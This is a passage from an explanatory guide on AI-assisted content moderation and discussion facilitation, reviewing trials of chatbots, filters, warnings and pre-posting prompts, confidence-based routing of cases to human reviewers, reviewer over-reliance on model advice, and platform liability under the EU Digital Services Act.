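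Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. The margin was modest, with a little over 56% preferring the AI statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's simulated election contributed most to the result. Asking a chatbot to summarise the thread without this step may therefore work less well.

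They also report that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion, but the revised ones gave the minority more than proportional weight. Whether that is a fault depends on the statement's purpose. If Ruth is the only shopkeeper in a group of cyclists, she may accept a statement only if it gives her objection extra weight.

Critics mostly object to the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the argument that a system built to maximise agreement can conflict with people's freedom to argue for what they think. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* wants AI to support the human relationships in a discussion. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the system gives participants no information and only looks for common ground among people who already have the information. If Ruth and Daniel are both wrong about the loading rules, a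 statement they both endorse can be wrong too.

A statement also leaves out whatever the model fails to identify as important. In interviews by Soobin Cho and colleagues, 14 Wikipedia editors said that AI summaries of disputes often missed points that mattered to their community. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate. However, they judged the idea without seeing any statements.

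### Failures in a transcript

An owner who reads through a trial run can learn to spot the usual failures quickly.

| Failure | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturing | General advice on conduct, repeated after each reply | The nonviolent communication moderator twice asked for a "respectful" discussion in almost the same terms |
| Empty validation | Praise or sympathy that would fit any thread | "Everyone's viewpoint is valuable", from the plain GPT-4 moderator |
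| False balance | The same criticism for people who behaved differently | A reminder to be civil that includes the woman who asked about vans |
| Taking sides | Arguments about the topic itself, or sympathy for only one party | Cosmo-XL told a user they would be "impressed" by China's progress |
| Excessive length | The message is longer than the posts it answers, and people reply to one part or none | The Socratic moderator wrote separate advice for two users, then a general appeal |
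| No recognisable request | Nobody could say what to do next | The reply about the colour of "red tide" |

Several of these problems can occur together, and fixing one can cause another. For example, a model instructed to be brief may drop the request and keep the thanks, while one instructed to be specific may start arguing about cycle lanes.

Two quick checks catch many problems with a message. The owner can paste it into an unrelated quarrel, and if it fits there equally well, it is too generic. The owner can also show the thread and the message to someone who hasn't seen the prompt and ask what each participant should do next. For the second draft above, that person ought to answer that Ruth should say when the lorries come and that both she and Daniel should stop the insults.

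## Measuring whether people behave better afterwards

A message can pass both of those checks and still not change how anyone behaves. If Ruth insults nobody else that day, the message may have calmed her, or she may have gone back to serving customers. Many tests of automated facilitators can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include a comparison group of similar people who got no message.

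### Four kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence about behaviour to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model judge's score | The message has the features the judge looks for | Whether anyone would act on it |
| Simulated users' reactions | The system runs, and some versions look worth testing on people | Whether people react the same way |
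| Participants' ratings | People found the message fair, clear or irritating | Whether they later behave differently |
| Later behaviour in a randomised trial | The intervention changed what people did, on average | Why it did, and whether it would elsewhere |

The disputes that Li and colleagues simulated belong in the second row, and the role play that Cho, Liu and colleagues ran belongs in the third.

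In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the message, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. But a trial is strong evidence only if it has enough participants and measures the right behaviour. Studies of the same intervention can also get different results. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, describes some studies in which counterspeech reduced further hate and others in which it provoked more. The results depended partly on how researchers designed each study and what they measured.

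### Chatbots for people who post insults

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tracked what people did after private conversations with a language model. Seven Reddit communities took part, ranging from 464,000 to 37 million members. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 people who had just had a comment removed that Perspective API also scored as toxic, and 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them either to receive messages from a chatbot or to control groups that received none.

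In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked why the person had written it. One version had no particular style, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and a third appealed to the community's norms and rules. Many people found these chatbots condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

For the second wave, the researchers told the chatbot to be casual and nonjudgmental, and not to bring up the removed comment. One version opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, while the other asked whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

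| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

Across both waves, 21% of conversations included some self-reflection and 21% included some hostility. One person admitted that they fought back because they had learned growing up that anyone who doesn't push back loses. Others said they knew they were being toxic and didn't mind.

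The gentler chatbots seem to have worked much better, but the researchers had also changed the invitation. They had first mentioned the flagged comment, but later asked only how the person interacted on Reddit. The two invitations probably attracted different people, so the new prompts may explain only part of the difference.

Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after. They measured average toxicity, the share of comments with a toxicity score above 0.5, and how much people posted. They also recorded whether moderators removed another of the person's comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. They found no significant change in any of these measures for any of the five chatbots, or for each wave's chatbots combined.

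### Why nothing changed

Only one in eight people accepted the invitation, so the result may not apply to those who declined. The low acceptance rate can't have biased the comparison, because people in the control groups had accepted too. Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, which left little to improve.

The evidence for this is mixed. People with more toxic histories were more often hostile to the chatbot, but the link was weak. Someone whose earlier comments had an average toxicity score of 0.3 was about six percentage points more likely to be hostile than someone with an average of 0.1. (The paper's text gives a rise of 0.801 in the probability, which is impossible with its own coefficient.) Earlier toxicity did not significantly predict self-reflection. The regression results imply that around 60–70% of people in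 the control groups had another comment removed within the month, so the participants as a whole had plenty of room to improve.

Moderators or their software had removed a comment from everyone in the trial, including the control groups, and the first invitation told people that their comment was toxic. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a conversation to a removal and, in the first wave, to a removal with a reason given.

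The contact with the chatbot was also brief, with each side typically sending three messages over about 21 minutes. That may be too little to affect an argument with a stranger three weeks later. But brevity alone is an unlikely explanation, because a prompt that takes seconds to read has changed behaviour on Twitter.

The models were also old. Participants talked to GPT-3.5 early in the study and GPT-4 later, and because the model depended on the date, comparing the two would be unreliable. A current model would probably sound less condescending. It is less clear that better conversations would improve behaviour, because in a small, non-randomised comparison, people who reflected on their behaviour did not improve measurably more than people who didn't.

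The most important limitation is the size of the groups. With the usual 5% significance test, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and d is measured in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

| Comparison in the Reddit trial | Chatbot group | Control group | Smallest detectable effect |
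|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, one chatbot | 98 to 106 | 91 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| First wave, all three together | 305 | 91 | 0.33 |
| Second wave, one chatbot | 113 to 135 | 249 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Second wave, both together | 248 | 249 | 0.25 |

The published estimates of the chatbots' effect on average toxicity are −0.09 standard deviations in the first wave and +0.05 in the second. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is almost exactly zero, with a 95% margin of about 0.14 either way. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The estimates for further removals are less precise. In the first wave, the 95% interval for the effect on the share of people with another removal runs from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 8.

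### Hiding posts on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two much larger trials on Nextdoor, where neighbours join with their real names and addresses. Each trial had 100,000 participants. In both, Nextdoor hid offensive content picked out by older classifiers, without telling the people who wrote it. Neither trial tested a language model as a moderator or facilitator.

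In the first trial, in 2022, software hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a classifier had predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read the comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. Readers could choose to see the hidden comments but did so less than 1% of the time. Hiding comments had no significant effect on eleven other measures, including visits, posts and offensive comments written.

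This could have been because the filter was so weak. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments with Perspective API almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid anything that scored 0.70 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%. But people visited, read and wrote about as much as before, and the amount of offensive content they wrote did not fall significantly.

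According to the paper's abstract, none of thirteen further measures changed significantly in the second trial, but the results section reports one that did. The average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell by 4.8% in the group with the filter and by 2.6% in the control group (p = 0.005 for the difference). A strict correction for thirteen tests would require a p-value below 0.0038, which this result narrowly misses. The effect is probably real anyway, because hiding toxic comments ought to lower the average toxicity of the rest. But it concerns what people saw, so it is better evidence that the filter worked than that anyone's behaviour changed.

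The Nextdoor trials had 50,000 people in each group, so they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the smallest effect the Reddit trial could reliably detect. They are therefore much stronger evidence of no effect, though more so for common behaviour than for rare. In the second trial, members visited about 12 times on average, and an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would change that by about 7%. They wrote only 0.002 offensive comments on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the same effect would be 0.001 comments, or half the average. The trial could therefore easily have missed a one-third drop in offensive commenting.

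Grüning and Katsaros also ran Bayesian tests, which they interpret as moderate to strong evidence of no effect. The tests deserve little weight because each used a sample of only 1,000 people. In the second trial, the same method favoured "no effect" even for views of offensive comments, which the filter had cut by 70%.

### Telling the author

Removing a comment and warning its author seems to change behaviour. The best evidence comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million Facebook comments. The study used the thresholds in Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement rather than a randomised trial, which would have meant leaving some threats up on purpose. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold, and deleted them and warned their authors if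 they scored above a higher one.

Comments just below and just above a threshold should be almost alike, so a sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably due to the intervention. Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee deletion, because user reports and other systems also play a part. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = change in later violations at the threshold / change in the share of comments deleted at the threshold.

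For example, if crossing the threshold raised the share deleted by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, the effect of deletion would be 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations per person.

Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment led to an estimated 0.117 fewer violations in the following week. Similar people just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the number. After 28 days the effect was still 0.11 standard deviations. People also commented less at first, but that effect faded. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of a deletion, other participants also broke the rules less often afterwards. Hiding comments had no significant effect on the people who posted them or on other participants.

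Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains why deletion worked and hiding didn't. That is plausible, but deletion also removed the comment completely and applied to comments with higher scores. Nobody has yet compared hiding with and without a notice in a trial like theirs. The Facebook figures may overstate the improvement because they count only violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to avoid detection by writing "1diot" could appear to have improved.

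Platforms can also prompt people before they post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users. When someone in the test group was about to send a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edits, 37 made the reply less offensive, 18 only disguised a swear word (for instance with asterisks), and three made the reply worse.

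Overall, the test group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with no significant change in total replies. Part of the benefit lasted, since people who had seen the prompt were less likely to write further offensive replies. People outside the trial who answered the flagged replies also behaved slightly better, with 2.9% of their answers to the test group being offensive, compared with 3.1% of their answers to the control group. But people became more likely to ignore the prompt each time they saw it.

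On Reddit, moderators of 33 communities wrote rules that triggered advice or blocked a post while someone was still drafting it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of these rules with 97,616 users, in which automatic removals fell by 35% and user reports by 9%. People did not become more active afterwards. The rules mostly looked for keywords and formats, such as a missing question mark, so the trial is better evidence for explaining rules early than for trying to calm people down.

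| Intervention | Effect on later offences, in standard deviations | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot conversation (Reddit) | None found | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Hiding without notice (Nextdoor) | None found | 0.02 |
| Deletion with a warning (Facebook, 28 days) | 0.11 fewer | 0.08 |
| Prompt before posting (Twitter) | 0.02 fewer | 0.01 |

These comparisons are rough because each study counted different things. Still, the Reddit trial would probably have missed an effect as large as that of a Facebook deletion, and would almost certainly have missed one the size of Twitter's. Its result therefore doesn't show that chatbots work less well than warnings or prompts.

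Effect sizes also depend on who takes part. The 6.4% reduction on Twitter was only 0.02 standard deviations because everyone in that trial had tried to send something offensive, and some people did so very often. On Nextdoor, where most members never write anything offensive, 0.02 standard deviations would have been a far larger percentage reduction.

### Simulated moderators

Simulations avoid the problem of sample size because researchers can create as many users as their budget allows. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) had a language model play 30 social media users with different backgrounds and personalities. They ran each simulation with and without a moderator who wrote to users after toxic posts, and kept everything else the same, which no trial with real people can do.

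The moderator, also a language model, had three versions. The neutral one could use any tone, the empathic one had to be kind, and the prescriptive one had to use its authority and warn of consequences. A fourth condition used a standard message.

| Moderator | Average change in total toxicity | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −8% | −11% to 0% |
| Empathic | −3% | −10% to +6% |
| Prescriptive | −2% | −5% to +6% |
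| Standard message | −2% | −6% to +5% |

Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation works better than a standard message. The neutral personalised version reduced toxicity in four of the five runs, but three of those reductions were significant only at a lenient 10% level. The other two personalised versions did only slightly better than the standard message. Banning users at their third toxic post reduced toxicity more than the messages did, but it also removed about a third of all content.

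The instructions to the simulated users affected toxicity far more than the moderator's tone did. The share of posts and comments that were toxic was 0.03% when the instructions did not mention toxic language and 27.43% when they allowed it. Fidone and colleagues chose to tell users to decide whether to use toxic language based on their personality and the context, which produced 8.12% and came closest to real Reddit comments.

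Fidone and colleagues also instructed simulated users who had received a moderator's message to take "past moderation" into account when deciding whether to be toxic. Real people get no such instruction, so some of the effect may come from the prompt. Matching the amount of toxicity on Reddit doesn't show that the simulated users react to moderators as people do, and Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that these reactions still need to be checked against human responses.

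Simulations without language models have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025), moderation stopped working when the researchers set high thresholds for toxicity and for intervention. Results like these can suggest what to test on people, such as whether a moderator should be free to choose its tone, but they can't replace those tests.

### A checklist for a trial

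The owner of the cycle-lane forum couldn't run a convincing trial alone. Detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations takes about 1,300 people in each of two groups. At the Reddit trial's response rate, that means more than 21,000 invitations. Several forums could run one together, though, and before it starts they should settle the following:

- The main outcome, and the smallest improvement that would justify the trouble. The organisers should publish both in advance, along with the number of people needed.
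- The comparison groups. Comparing a model's message with silence tests the intervention and the model together. Adding a group that gets a stock message, and another that gets a message from a human facilitator, would help show whether the model itself contributes anything.
- Whether to randomise people or threads. Everyone in a thread reads a public message, so chance should assign whole threads. People in the same thread influence one another, which raises the number needed by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per thread and ρ is how strongly their behaviour is correlated. With five people per thread and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 40% more people.
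- Who counts. The results should include people who ignored the message. They should also record who left, because someone who quits the forum in disgust will post no further insults there.
- How to measure toxicity. Human raters who don't know which group a comment came from should check a sample, including disguised insults. The classifier that triggers the message shouldn't also be the only judge of whether it worked.
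- How long to follow people. A month is a reasonable minimum, and repeated messages need a separate count because the first may work best. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites evidence that the same intervention can have very different effects on different users and at different times, so the organisers should also name in advance any groups they want to compare.
- What happens to bystanders. On the cycle-lane forum, the trial should record whether the woman who asked about vans posts again, and whether Daniel's friends keep piling on. An intervention that silences Ruth and drives the other woman away has not improved the discussion, even if toxicity falls.
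- Consent. Foote and colleagues asked first, told people about the research and accepted only adults, which was fair to participants but limited the results to those who were willing. Twitter relied on an internal ethics review. For the Nextdoor trials, the university approvals that Grüning and Katsaros list are dated months after each trial began. Forums should get an independent review before starting, announce the trial to everyone who might read the messages, and let people opt out.
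- Which cases to leave out. Threats and other serious violations need the usual response in every group. The organisers should also agree on when to stop early if a message is making quarrels worse.
- Publication. Forums and any company that supplies the model should agree beforehand to publish the result whatever it is, with the margin of error. Nextdoor accepted such a condition, and without it the two null results might never have appeared.

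## Deciding which cases people review

A model that has done well in a trial will still get some rulings wrong, and a forum needs people to find and correct them. These reviewers can't read every post, so the owner has to choose which cases they see. They will miss any mistakes in the rest.

### Dividing the work

| Arrangement | Mistakes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| The model advises and a person decides every case | Wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts |
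| The model decides clear cases and passes on the rest | Wrongful removals and missed violations that looked clear to the model |
| The model decides everything and people hear appeals | Wrongful removals whose authors don't appeal, and violations that nobody reports |

When a model advises reviewers, an owner can reduce their work by showing them only the posts the model flags, but the reviewers will then never see the violations it misses.

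The law requires some platforms to offer appeals, but appeals give a distorted sample of a model's mistakes. Ruth is angry and will probably contest the removal of "idiot", even though the ruling was right. If the model wrongly hid the question about delivery vans, the woman who asked it might leave without appealing. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore a poor estimate of the model's error rate.

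### Routing by confidence

Software usually relies on the model's confidence to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. The model returns a ruling with a confidence score, and the software corrects the score if the model's scores tend to be too high or too low. If the score is then above a threshold, the ruling takes effect. Otherwise, a person reviews the case.

The score can be the probability that the model assigned to its answer, or a number that the model gives when asked how sure it is. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two in six older open models on about 1,400 test items, half of them harmful. The stated numbers were closer to the models' actual accuracy, but the probabilities were better at ranking doubtful rulings below sound ones. Some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 mini, don't provide the probabilities, so a forum that uses one of these models has to rely on stated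 confidence.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the rulings it makes with 90% confidence are right. All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with a single number, T, fitted on labelled examples:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(1/T)),

where p is the original confidence. A T above 1 lowers the score. For OLMo-2-7B the best value was 2.7, which turns a confidence of 99% into 85%. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 9.0, which turns 99% into 62%. This correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

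The correction doesn't change how rulings rank by confidence, so it can't help find a model's mistakes if the model is as confident in them as in its correct rulings. OLMo was one of the best-calibrated models before correction, but its confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed review. When the least confident half of its rulings went to people, the error rate on the other half was 25%, compared with 32% for all its rulings. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate was 4% on the half that people didn't review, compared with 14% for all its rulings.

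The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. If s is the corrected confidence and the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, the software should pass on any case with a confidence below 95%.

Several signals together can work better than one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict when a moderation model was wrong. Its inputs were the probability of the moderation model's answer, the moderation model's stated confidence and whether it had labelled the case inconclusive. The moderation model could also label the reason a case was inconclusive. If the comment "You must work for the council" appears without its thread, there is too little evidence to judge it, and it should go to an experienced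 reviewer. If a comment sneers at someone's livelihood and the rule bans only "personal attacks", the policy has a gap, and the case should go to whoever writes the rules.

In one test, GPT-4o mini made 150 mistakes in about 900 rulings. The published scores imply that a threshold on probability alone sent 339 cases to human reviewers and caught 119 of the mistakes. The combined signals sent only 148 cases to reviewers and caught 105.

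Bachar and colleagues report that combining signals cut costs by 71% compared with the best single signal, but their formula counts the saving from each caught mistake twice. When each saving is counted once, the combined signals cost about 7% less than having no reviewers, and the probability threshold costs 65% more. These figures rest on the paper's assumption that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake. If a mistake cost ten times as much as a review, either method would cut the total cost by more than half.

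Asking a model to reason step by step may not improve its confidence scores. In Bachar and colleagues' tests, it made models more confident and worsened their calibration, but Hu found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason was much better calibrated than the original. Because these results differ, an owner should test the exact setup the forum will use.

### Jev and Laya at a confidence of 0.8

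Mazzoni and Failla checked how many of Jev's and Laya's rulings had a confidence of at least 0.8, and how accurate those rulings were.

| Benchmark | System | Accuracy, all rulings | Share at 0.8 or more | Accuracy at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| PluRule, six largest communities | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |
| PluRule, full test set | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
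| PluRule, full test set | Laya | 37.1% | 4.4% | 56.0% |
| HateModerate | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| HateModerate | Laya | 22.0% | 5.2% | 27.9% |
| OLID | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| ModerationBench | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| ModerationBench | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

Jev's confident rulings were always more accurate than its rulings overall. On ModerationBench, the set of Bluesky posts, it made about 13 mistakes in every 100 rulings. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, people would review 28 of every 100 cases, including about nine of the mistakes, but would not see the other four or so.

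The same threshold would work badly on Reddit. On the full PluRule test, almost a third of Jev's confident rulings were wrong, whereas a well-calibrated system would get at most 20% wrong. This test also requires the system to name the broken rule. An owner therefore can't copy a threshold from another forum or another task.

Laya's confidence rarely reached 0.8, and on ModerationBench its confident rulings were slightly less accurate than its rulings overall. In another test on the six Reddit communities, its average confidence was about 22% whether it was right or wrong. Calibration could raise its average confidence to match its accuracy, but the threshold would still pick cases for review roughly at random.

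### Unseen mistakes and random audits

Suppose a platform makes 100,000 rulings a day, and a model decides 80% of them automatically with 97% accuracy. The model gets 2,400 of its 80,000 rulings wrong, and no reviewer sees those errors. The other 20,000 cases go to reviewers, who at 60 cases an hour need about 333 hours, or 48 people working seven hours each.

Now suppose the model would be right on only 80% of those 20,000 harder cases. If it decided everything, it would make another 4,000 mistakes, for a total of 6,400 a day before appeals. Having people decide all 100,000 cases would take 1,667 hours.

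In practice the platform doesn't know that the model is right 97% of the time, and its reviewers can't find out from the cases they receive, because those are the doubtful ones. They also need to check a random sample of the automatic rulings. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E².

For an error rate of 3% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 4,500 rulings, or 75 hours of work.

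A sample of that size can still contain too few removals to estimate their error rate precisely. If 1,600 of the 80,000 automatic rulings were removals, the sample would contain only about 90 of them. An estimate that 30% of removals were wrong would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points. The platform should sample removals separately, over several days if necessary.

Auditors shouldn't see the model's verdict, and at least two should judge each case, because professionals make mistakes too. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* notes that users also adapt to automated checks, for instance by replacing blocked words with emojis or similar-sounding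 words. The platform therefore has to repeat its audits.

### Triggers other than low confidence

Low confidence alone is a poor trigger for human review because models are often confident when they are wrong. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items in Hu's test, and on harmless items its confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. Misleading vocabulary can also cause models to miss harmful posts with confidence. Hartmann and colleagues found that positive words contributed to about 10% of the cases in which commercial services missed hateful posts.

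Severity should therefore count as well, and the cost rule already allows for this. If a mistake about a credible threat did a thousand times more harm than a review costs, even 99.8% confidence would be too low to skip the review.

A person should review posts about self-harm however confident the model is, because the model could hurt someone by hiding a plea for help or by leaving up encouragement to self-harm. These posts also need a separate, faster queue, since a correct decision the next day may come too late.

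Political speech needs extra review because a model's mistakes about it can favour one side, as they did when Wang and colleagues varied the supposed author's party. A forum about council decisions would have too many political posts for people to review them all, so its owner could have them review every removal of a political post and a random sample of the political posts the model left up.

A threshold set on English posts may be wrong for minority languages, and Hu's calibration results cover only English. The forum needs labelled examples in each language and reviewers who can read it. If the forum has neither for a language, it shouldn't let the model automatically remove posts in that language.

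Disagreement between framings can reveal uncertainty that the confidence score doesn't show. If a platform makes 100,000 rulings a day and 4.4% of them flip, as in the earlier example, sending every flipped case to a person would add at most 4,400 cases a day, or about 73 hours of review.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is willing to overrule the model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation that distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make: following a system's incorrect advice and overlooking problems it didn't flag.

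In the most relevant experiment, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group worked without AI help, another saw a single suggested law with a short reason, and the last saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

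| Advice | Single suggestion, correct choices | Arguments for and against, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the model's advice was wrong, people did 28 points better with arguments for and against than with a single suggestion, a gap far too large to be chance. When the advice was right, they did 4.7 points worse, which may be chance. If both gaps are real, the single suggestion gives better results overall only when the advice is right more than about 86% of the time. A model's advice is least reliable on the cases it passes to people, so arguments for and against would probably suit those cases better. However, they take longer to read, and the median decision time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for the single suggestion.

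When the advice was wrong, Sekwenz and colleagues made the argument for the wrong law stronger. People still resisted the wrong advice more often than they resisted a single wrong suggestion. But the arguments didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and the participants were ordinary users with no moderation training. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels also shifted toward a model's suggestions on a subjective task, and leaves open whether experts would resist better.

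*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) also reports that explanations by GPT-3, which is now obsolete, led people to misjudge about 20% of tweets, and that showing explanations for both verdicts reduced the risk.

A model's verdict alone may not help reviewers, even when it contains useful information. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They always saw the label given by one group of annotators, and sometimes got extra help. They were right 49.8% of the time without extra help, 48.2% with a model's prediction and 60.9% with specific cues that those annotators had tended to miss. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of a larger group of annotators, so the cues helped people predict that view, which may differ from the correct reading of a forum's rule.

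Deferring to good advice can make decisions fairer. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants. Without advice, participants showed several biases in favour of the merchants, the more powerful party. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from the judgments of real moderators, so the study does not measure the quality of a model's own advice.

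The design of the review page also affects how many mistakes reviewers correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If a reviewer can accept a removal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, some wrongful removals will stand simply because reversing them takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests making the workload the same whatever the model proposes.

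Reviewers can also decide before they see the model's ruling, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. The software then shows the ruling only if it differs from theirs. An owner can measure how often reviewers defer to the model by slipping in cases with known answers and wrong suggestions. In the worked example, 4,000 of the 20,000 cases passed to reviewers each day would come with a wrong suggestion. If reviewers accepted half of those, they would add 2,000 mistakes to the 2,400 in the automatic rulings.

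### What a stated reason is good for

Reviewers often see the model's reason along with its ruling, but the reason may be plausible and still omit what influenced the ruling. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which stereotypes influenced models' answers but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the stereotypes. A model that flags a comment partly because of the author's presumed political party could likewise cite only the comment's "hostile tone". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the reason can also change when the same model rules on the same post again.

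Wang and colleagues asked models to explain their false positives and mostly got stock phrases. One explanation was that "Can you read?" was toxic because the writer probably meant to belittle someone. The researchers had asked why the comment was toxic, which presupposed the wrong answer. A review page with the question "Why does this post break the rule?" likewise presupposes that the post breaks it.

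A model's stated reasons can still help a reviewer guess how it will treat similar posts. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict how other models would answer. When they saw those models' explanations, they corrected about a third of their wrong predictions about the best models tested.

Reviewers can also test a model's stated reason by editing the post and checking whether the verdict changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it, then had them judge the edited text. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to name the key evidence,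 their edits matched human explanations better but changed the verdict less often. A reason that sounds right to a reviewer may therefore be a worse description of how the model reached its verdict.

Suppose the model hides a post by Ruth and gives the word "idiot" as the reason. The reviewer can first check whether Ruth was insulting Daniel or quoting someone else. That settles whether the ruling is right, regardless of what caused it. To test the stated reason, the reviewer can delete the word and run the model again. If the model still hides the post, something else in the post or the prompt was enough to produce the ruling.

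## Who answers for the mistakes

When a platform's model removes a post by mistake, the platform's operator has to explain the removal, restore the post and make up for any loss. A model can draft the explanation, but the operator remains responsible, even if it rents the model from another company.

### From a wrong removal to a remedy

Suppose the cycle-lane discussion takes place on a large platform in the EU, and a model removes the question about delivery vans as spam. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives the woman who asked it several ways to respond.

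| Step | Who can explain | Who can restore the post | Who can compensate her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model removes the post | The platform, in a notice with reasons | The platform | Nobody yet |
| She complains to the platform | The staff who supervise complaints | The platform, without undue delay if she is right | The platform, if it chooses |
| She goes to a certified dispute body | The body, in its decision | Still the platform, because the decision isn't binding | The platform, but only for the costs of the dispute |
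| She sues | The court | The platform, on the court's order | The platform, if its breach of the Act caused her a loss |

Under Article 17, the notice must give the facts and the rule behind the removal, and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Models often pick the wrong rule, so a platform that uses its model to write these notices will sometimes give users a false reason.

The Act lets software remove the post without human involvement. But Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from taking them "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform could try to comply by having a model recommend a decision and a person approve it. That would be a weak safeguard if the person had a few seconds per case, since people often accept a model's wrong suggestion even when they have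 minutes to think.

The Act sets no fixed deadline for restoring a post. If the platform restores the question a week later, the residents will have finished their discussion, and the woman will have no financial loss to claim for. Compensation matters more to someone like Ruth if a model deletes the page where her shop takes orders.

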